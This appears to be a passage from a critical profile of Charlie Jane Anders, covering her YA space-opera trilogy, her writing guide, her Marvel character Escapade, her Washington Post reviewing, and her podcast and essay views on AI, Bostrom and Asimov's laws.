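### *Promises Stronger Than Darkness*

By the start of the third book (2023), Marrant has deposed the queen and banished Elza. Argentian's mind has taken over Tina's body, so Tina has become the hero she longed to be, but her friends have lost her. A mechanism named the Bereavement has placed small black holes beside the suns of inhabited planets, and the black holes will devour those suns in 300 days. Travelling in a ship called the *Undisputed Training Bra Disaster*, the friends try to find the mechanism and stop it.

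Rachael has to lead them, and makes Elza a "Tactical Ballgown", which Salon Futura's *Promises Stronger Than Darkness* compares to a pink Iron Man suit. Reader Writer Fanboy's *Promises Stronger Than Darkness* (2023) points out that even more of the crew tell the story. They include Kez, who is genderfluid and whose pronoun changes every few chapters, and the beetle-like Wyndgonk, who has at least nine eyes and whose pronoun is "fire". Anders said characters in this book keep discovering that finding out who they are matters less than finding out what group they want to belong to.

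The EverySpeak, the translator that was so helpful in the first book, now causes trouble. Anders consulted linguists about it, though she suspected the result would horrify them. The device often paraphrases, and its designers built it partly for its users' comfort, so it serves marginalized species worst. The reader-reviewer enne, in *Promises Stronger Than Darkness*, had been waiting for the series to address who made the device and for whom. Its flaws are a good correction to the earlier wish fulfillment, since a machine can get your pronoun right and still mistranslate you. The trilogy's most popular example of alien thinking may be the Grattna, who have three eyes and three wings and use a logic with three values instead of two. *The Unstoppable Trilogy* (2024), a review of the series, picks them as its favorite creation and praises how naturally Anders worked philosophy and language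 into their scenes.

Tina's vow is tested hardest at the end, when saving the galaxy seems to require killing a few thousand morally compromised people. She thinks of an alternative at the last moment, which is convenient, and a skeptic could say it spares her the choice that the trilogy has been building toward. Anders said she wanted to avoid pat answers. She would like to believe that killing is always wrong, but thought that if she lived in Ukraine she would want to fight back. She was sure only that, as one of her characters says, if you take a life, you should "hold a funeral in your mind" for the dead.

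*The Unstoppable Trilogy* raises one reservation about the books, which is the number of people who die when spaceships blow things up. Such deaths are easy to overlook in a space opera, and they seem inconsistent with Tina's horror at killing face to face. But Anders does address them. After the crew destroys an enemy ship, they debate at length whether it was a war crime.

The harshest review of *Promises Stronger than Darkness*, the third book, came from Pauline Morgan of the British Fantasy Society, who hadn't read the first two. She found the book unsophisticated and the crew confusing. She also couldn't believe in romances between species that had evolved separately, or in ships that cross the galaxy as if driving between towns. Her confusion comes partly from starting with the third book, since Kirkus Reviews (2023) considered knowledge of the earlier volumes "a must", though it praised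 the recaps. Her scientific objections are fair wherever one starts. Salon Futura's reviewer also doubted that the timelines would work, but didn't think this mattered in a space opera. The same reviewer found the large cast "a little difficult to control".

The three volumes won the Locus Award for best young-adult book in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each was also a finalist for the Lodestar, the young-adult prize presented alongside the Hugos, but none won. In September 2021 Amazon Studios was developing a television series based on the first book with the actor Michael B. Jordan's company. Anders's web page still describes the series as coming soon.

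Anders told Locus in April 2023 that she would probably write only standalone novels for the foreseeable future. If the ending of a standalone doesn't fit, she can go back and change the first hundred pages, but by the third book of a trilogy, readers already have the first book.

### *Never Say You Can't Survive*

While writing the trilogy, Anders published a weekly online essay during 2020 about making up stories when life is going badly. She revised the essays heavily for *Never Say You Can't Survive* (2021), a mixture of memoir and writing guide. Her main argument is that writing fiction helps the writer, whatever becomes of the result. Her best evidence is her own life. In elementary school, a special-education teacher helped her with her schoolwork by encouraging her to invent silly stories, and she later found writing the weekly essays therapeutic. Her experience doesn't prove that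 writing fiction will help everyone, but the advice is easy to try.

Anders advises writers to use world-building, the invention of a story's setting and history, as a deliberate distraction from the news. She had followed this advice herself when she built a large private wiki of alien species and galactic history for the trilogy. Most of that material never appeared in the books.

The guide also tells writers to be wary of the standard workshop advice that characters need "agency", the power to make choices that change events. It mentions the word once, to warn that it carries "Eurocentric cis male notions" of rugged individualism, as Anders recalled in a newsletter essay, *I Don't Talk About Agency in Writing*. She then concedes that the hero of a story about searching for the Elf King's magic bidet should probably spend some time looking for it. Her objection fits the trilogy, in which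 the lone hero has to learn to depend on other people. It fits less well with her comment to Publishers Weekly that teenagers must drive everything in YA, which is close to what most writing teachers mean by agency.

Reviewing *Dreams Bigger than Heartbreak*, emmalita (2022) considered the novel closely related to the writing guide, *Never Say You Can't Survive*. Rachael's story complicates the connection, because her art helps save the galaxy but the effort leaves her unable to draw. In the novel, at least, creativity can also be something a person has to recover from. The guide won the 2022 Hugo for best related work, a category mostly for nonfiction about the field.

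### Escapade

Anders likes being a beginner. After writing for television, including the 2021 series *Y: The Last Man*, she learned to write young adult fiction and then comics. For Marvel she helped create Shela Sexton, also known as Escapade, a trans superhero who first appeared in *Marvel's Voices: Pride* in June 2022. Escapade is a mutant, the X-Men comics' term for a person born with powers.

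Escapade is a thief with a bag of gadgets, and her power is to trade places with someone or borrow anything that is true of them for a few hours. If a man is holding her at gunpoint, she can switch their positions so that she is holding the gun on him. If she loses a fight, she can make her opponent the injured one, but the injuries return to her when the effect wears off. If she got close enough to the president of the United States, she could be president for an afternoon. The power often goes wrong, and Escapade makes many mistakes, which Anders said was her favorite trait in a character.

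Marvel had planned a solo comic for Escapade, then asked Anders to write *New Mutants*, an established X-Men title, and include Escapade as a major character. That led to the 2023 series *New Mutants: Lethal Legion*. Anders had more freedom than she expected. Her editor, Sarah Brunstad, suggested the villains, which helped because Anders didn't know which ones were available. Pacing was the hard part, and she had to learn to put less on each page and leave the artist room for the big moments. Anders wanted Escapade "to get her heart broken a little bit" and learn from experience.

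## Reviews, podcast and essays, including her views on AI

Anders continued to work as a critic after she left io9. She started a podcast with Newitz in 2018, reviewed books for *The Washington Post* from 2022 until early 2026, and writes a free weekly newsletter, *Happy Dancing*. She has made most of her comments about artificial intelligence in the podcast and the newsletter.

### The *Washington Post* column

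Her first pieces for the *Post* were opinion articles. In her early 2026 newsletter essay *I'm Still Not Over Losing My Book Review Gig*, Anders wrote that the paper considered giving her a regular opinion column, but that she found being a pundit less fun than she had always dreamed. She is still proud of one of her opinion articles, about trans children. In September 2022 she became the paper's monthly reviewer of science fiction and fantasy, according to the Clarke Foundation's profile of her, *The Sir Arthur Clarke Imagination in Service to Society Awardee*. She also picked the year's best books in the field from 2022 to 2025.

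She had about 200 words for each book, and fewer when she fitted more books into a column. With so little space, she mostly wrote about books she had loved or had enjoyed with some reservations, which was close to the rule she had followed for books at io9. She thinks she might have written more harsh reviews if she had had more space. Still, she tried to say in each review how the book used its narrative devices and whether they worked.

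Anders distinguishes a critic from a consumer. A consumer buys a product wanting it to do a certain thing, and so writes, "I wanted more X, and this book gave me Y instead". She says she often finds this in reviews by ordinary readers and sees nothing wrong with it, but she thought her own job was to meet a book on its own terms. This approach suits short reviews of good books. It is less helpful with a book that succeeds at something not worth doing. Her mock-serious praise of *Transformers* at io9 was funny because she was just as generous to a film that didn't deserve it.

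The *Post* let her choose any books except those it had set aside for full-length reviews, which kept her from writing about a couple she loved. She often went out of her way to pick strange and difficult books from small presses and marginalized authors. Choosing books mattered to her at least as much as judging them, because a critic with room for only a handful a month makes the most important decision when choosing them. She never ran short of good books, and was encouraged to find that many of the popular ones were good too.

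The column no longer exists. On February 4, 2026, the *Post* told its staff that it was closing its books section, Book World, and laying off a third of its employees, as Publishers Weekly reported in *WashPo Nixes Books Section Amid Widespread Layoffs* (2026). The paper had relaunched Book World only in 2022, and one of the section's editors said its traffic was "quite good on the whole". The Associated Press, whose reviews many smaller papers reprinted, had stopped publishing book reviews the previous September. Anders learned on social media that she had lost the job. A few weeks later, she wrote that she didn't know how, or whether, she would keep reviewing, since it is a lot of work to do unpaid and without much chance of reaching people outside her own circle.

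Someone remarked to Anders that she had now lost two dream jobs because of billionaires. The first was Peter Thiel, who paid for the lawsuit by the wrestler Hulk Hogan that bankrupted Gawker, and the second was Jeff Bezos, who owns the *Post*. The remark simplifies what happened at io9. Anders left two months before Gawker filed for bankruptcy, and she said at the time that she was leaving because of a novel she couldn't finish.

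In the same essay she calls algorithms "the enemy of curation" and says that only a human can curate, though she doesn't really argue for the second claim. Her better argument is that she has biases and obsessions like anyone else, so a culture needs many experienced people choosing rather than one judgment deciding for everyone. That counts equally against one recommendation system serving millions of readers and one very powerful critic, but it doesn't show that software must choose badly.

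She also worries about what the algorithms will recommend. Around the time she lost the column, people were newly excited about getting rich from AI-written novels, a scheme she thinks depends on algorithms pushing such books at readers. Her time in television had convinced her that new ideas now come mainly from books. Studios wanted sequels and remakes from the writers they hired, and turned to recent novels when they needed something original. If she is right, whether anyone notices an odd first novel from a small press matters to film and television as well as publishing.

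### *Our Opinions Are Correct*

Anders and Newitz launched their podcast in March 2018 to talk about science fiction and society. In each episode they discuss one subject, play clips and read passages aloud. Listeners pay for it through the subscription site Patreon and get extra "mini episodes" and a chat server in return. The podcast won the Hugo for best fancast, a category for non-professional audio and video series, in 2019, 2020 and 2022. Newitz described it as fortnightly in a 2025 newsletter, *robots are obsessed with 1990s web aesthetics*, and Anders still referred to "our podcast" in May 2026.

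The Our Opinions Are Correct episode on AI, *Silicon Valley vs. Science Fiction*, came out in March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It began a series on how technology companies misread science fiction. Newitz had done the research, and the hosts agreed about nearly everything. Their main target was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Nobody was there to defend Bostrom or the companies, so the other side appears only in clips and quotations.

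Anders said that companies claim science fiction as their inspiration but use it "retroactively to spruce up and justify their products". Her examples were Meta, which took its name from the metaverse in Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash*, and the meal drink Soylent, which recalls the film *Soylent Green*. Both stories are dystopias, so these are good examples of people missing the point of a story, but they don't show that the companies chose the story after the product. Newitz mentioned that Silicon Valley investors like to recommend far-future novels about superintelligent machines, and that in 2021 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended an Isaac Asimov story about one. Some of these people may have wanted to build what they had read about.

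Newitz made the harshest charges in the episode, arguing that AI companies talk about the end of the world as a form of marketing and comparing parts of *Superintelligence* to *The Bell Curve*, a notorious 1990s book about race and IQ. Anders found Bostrom's ideas about improving humans just as disturbing. She added a more charitable explanation for the companies' talk, which was that someone who believes such a machine is inevitable may sincerely conclude that careful people should be the ones to build it.

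Anders reacted most strongly to OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which she said creeped her out. If economic value makes something count as a mind, she asked, what about a human being who contributes nothing to the economy? The definition also leaves out original ideas, wants and dreams. But OpenAI was setting a threshold for what a machine can do, not defining who counts as a person. Later in the episode, Anders said that nobody can define intelligence. That is a good reason to measure work instead. Her objection is stronger as a comment on OpenAI's priorities, since the company could have named any goal for its machines and picked paid labor.

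### Paperclips and Pascal

Anders didn't think the machines in two of Bostrom's thought experiments sounded intelligent. An intelligent being "would not interpret things so literally", she said. In his best-known one, the owner of a superintelligent machine asks for as many paperclips as possible, and the machine converts the Earth, and perhaps the universe, into paperclips. In the other, someone asks a machine to make people smile, and it takes control of their facial muscles.

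Bostrom had answered this in his book. The machine may understand what its owner meant, but understanding a goal is different from sharing it. A lawyer who finds a loophole in a tax law usually knows what the legislators intended. If a machine's goal is to produce paperclips, greater intelligence will make it better at producing them and won't by itself give it a reason to stop. Bostrom makes this distinction even in the clip that Newitz played. He proposes a machine that uses its intelligence to learn what people value, then adds that its makers must also motivate it to pursue those values. Anders replied that a machine let loose on the internet would learn some terrible values, and pointed out that ChatGPT needed filters to stop it from repeating racist material. That is a fair worry about what a machine would learn, but it doesn't answer Bostrom's point about motivation.

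She was also unimpressed by the case for preparing for such a disaster. Drawing on a critical article in *Technology Review*, she compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should behave as if God exists because even a tiny chance of eternal hell outweighs everything else. The usual objection to the wager is that there are many possible gods, and Anders similarly objected that nobody can prepare for every unlikely catastrophe. Her objection works against anyone who thinks the chance of disaster is minute but the stakes alone justify preparing for it. However, *Superintelligence* argues that disaster is a likely result of building such a machine carelessly, and preparing for a substantial risk is more like insuring a house against fire. The comparison with Pascal assumes that the probability is tiny, which is the point in dispute.

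Anders asked which humans the companies had in mind when they tried to give AI systems human values, an effort known in the field as alignment. She suspected it would be Silicon Valley's not very diverse population. OpenAI had written that it would have to decide whose values its systems should follow, but left that question for later. Anders found this odd for a company that considered the problem a matter of human survival.

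### Asimov's laws

In February 2024, Anders and Newitz discussed the three laws of robotics from Asimov's *I, Robot* as guests on another podcast. Under the first law, a robot may not injure a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The second law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first. The third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two.

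Newitz called the laws a recipe for enslavement. Anders agreed, arguing that they are cruel because a robot clever enough to follow such complicated conditions must still rank its own existence below every human order, however trivial. Her example was the *Doctor Who* story "Robot", in which a machine with similar instructions develops something like an Oedipus complex.

This objection applies only to a machine that has a mind. In 2023 Anders had said that ChatGPT was not "alive in any meaningful sense", so she was not calling for it to be freed. She is sympathetic to imaginary machines, as in *All the Birds in the Sky*, but thinks real ones are programs that people mistake for characters.

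Her other argument was that ethics can't be reduced to a series of logic gates that produces the right answer. Logic is part of ethics, she said, but so are empathy and the details of a person's situation. As Newitz pointed out, the stories in *I, Robot* are about the laws going wrong, so Asimov might have agreed. Bostrom agrees, at least about programming. In the clip on the 2023 episode, he said that writing out everything people care about in a computer language would be "a task beyond hopeless", so he wanted machines to learn it instead. Anders sees the same difficulty as a reason to doubt the whole project.

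### The Clarke Foundation award

The Arthur C. Clarke Foundation gave Anders its award for Imagination in Service to Society on November 20, 2025. This award is separate from the Arthur C. Clarke Award for novels. The foundation also honored the microbiologist Emmanuelle Charpentier, who helped develop CRISPR gene editing. Anders gave a speech, "The Enemy of Imagination", and published it in *Happy Dancing* the next day.

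Anders worried only about the onstage conversation, because the host, journalist Steve Scully, wanted the winners to discuss AI. Some donors in the audience were AI enthusiasts. She said what she thought as calmly as she could, talked to some of the donors afterward, and reported that nobody got too upset.

A week later she took up forecasting in general. Old science fiction often made predictions for dates so near that they soon proved wrong. *Star Trek* put a great war over eugenics in the 1990s, and *Space: 1999* had a Moon base by the year in its title. In *Visions of the Future Should Come With an Expiration Date*, Anders (2025) said she was grateful for this because it keeps people from getting stuck in somebody else's old future. She proposed treating predictions as "colorful hallucinations" that reveal even more about the person making them than about that person's time and place.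 She said this made her love such visions more, though her view is more skeptical than one might expect from someone whose TED talk, "Go Ahead, Dream About the Future", has had more than 4.3 million views.

But the same essay includes "the A.I. bubble will burst" among the events she considers easy to predict. By her own rule, this prediction is mainly evidence about her. She doesn't say how or when the bubble will burst, so the prediction can't be proved wrong by a date passing, as *Space: 1999* was.

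### Technology she loves

By January 2026 Anders felt she had become "a broken record" about the harm technology does, so she made a list of the technology she was grateful for. It included the penicillin that saved her mother as a small child, scholarly articles she can download, and the hormones and surgery that have allowed her to live as she does. She adores her Roomba, an older model that cleans the floor without AI. In *I Love Technology*, Anders (2026) described cryptocurrencies, the metaverse and, most recently, generative AI as things companies have pushed on people who never asked for them.

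Nobody asked for the videocassette recorder before it existed either, and Anders remembers her family's with affection. Newitz noted in 2023 that millions of people took up ChatGPT within a couple of months. Anders's more interesting claim is that the people who run these companies want to be heroes and geniuses, and don't find it glamorous enough to make something that quietly works. As evidence, she cited a Mac operating system update that rearranged her screen and gave her a headache.

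Her view of the software itself had hardly changed. In 2023 she had called ChatGPT and the image generators "really impressive", but called the idea that they were close to thinking for themselves "pure hype". Now she wrote that with enough money and computing power, a chatbot or video generator could become "something that looks extremely impressive", and asked, "why bother?" She allowed that some versions of AI "actually work and are useful". One of them may be the speech-to-text software she uses to dictate her essays, and used for most of *Never Say You Can't Survive*. It has become more annoying lately. She sometimes sees a perfect transcript of her words appear, and seconds later the AI changes it to what she supposedly should have said.

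### Magic and machines

Anders made her fullest statement on AI in May 2026, when she looked back at the Clarke event in *Do Witchcraft, Fuck AI*. She wrote that the technology "cannot and will not replace or even meaningfully supplement human beings" (Anders, 2026). She made an exception for machine learning, the technique of training software on examples, which she considered suitable mostly for sorting large data sets and speeding up coding.

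Part of this is wrong. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, made with AI's help, of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. That is a meaningful supplement to a human being, and it goes well beyond sorting data. Her dictation software is a more modest example. She has a stronger case on prose. In *The human voice*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) admired Alpöge's note about the proof because it was "so clearly and beautifully human", and complained that AI companies' own publications were acquiring a certain "smoothness" as they included more machine-written text. But this is one reader's impression, and it concerns announcements, not novels.

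Most of the essay is about Clarke's Third Law, that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. Anders considers the law empty because its conclusion is built into the words "sufficiently advanced". She compares it to saying that a meatball sub tasty enough to kill people would kill anyone who ate it. She also considers it false, since whoever built the technology could tell it from magic. This second objection is a little unfair to Clarke, who was surely thinking of people who come across a machine without knowing how it works.

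Anders is annoyed mainly by how people use Clarke's law. She thinks Clarke meant it as permission for science-fiction writers to include things they couldn't explain, such as faster-than-light travel. Others quote it to suggest that fantasy is only science fiction whose characters don't understand the science yet. Anders objects that this leaves no room for mystery, and that when a witch turns a man into a newt, nobody needs to know where the rest of his mass went. She sees the same wish to explain and control everything in the claim that everyone will soon use AI to write.

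Anders sees making up a story as the closest most people come to doing magic. Writers move imaginary people around and find something on the page that they couldn't have predicted, even with an outline. She is describing how writing feels, which can't settle what a machine can produce, because a reader sees only the page. But it does explain why a good machine-written novel wouldn't change her mind, since nobody gets the benefits she described in *Never Say You Can't Survive* when software writes the story for them.
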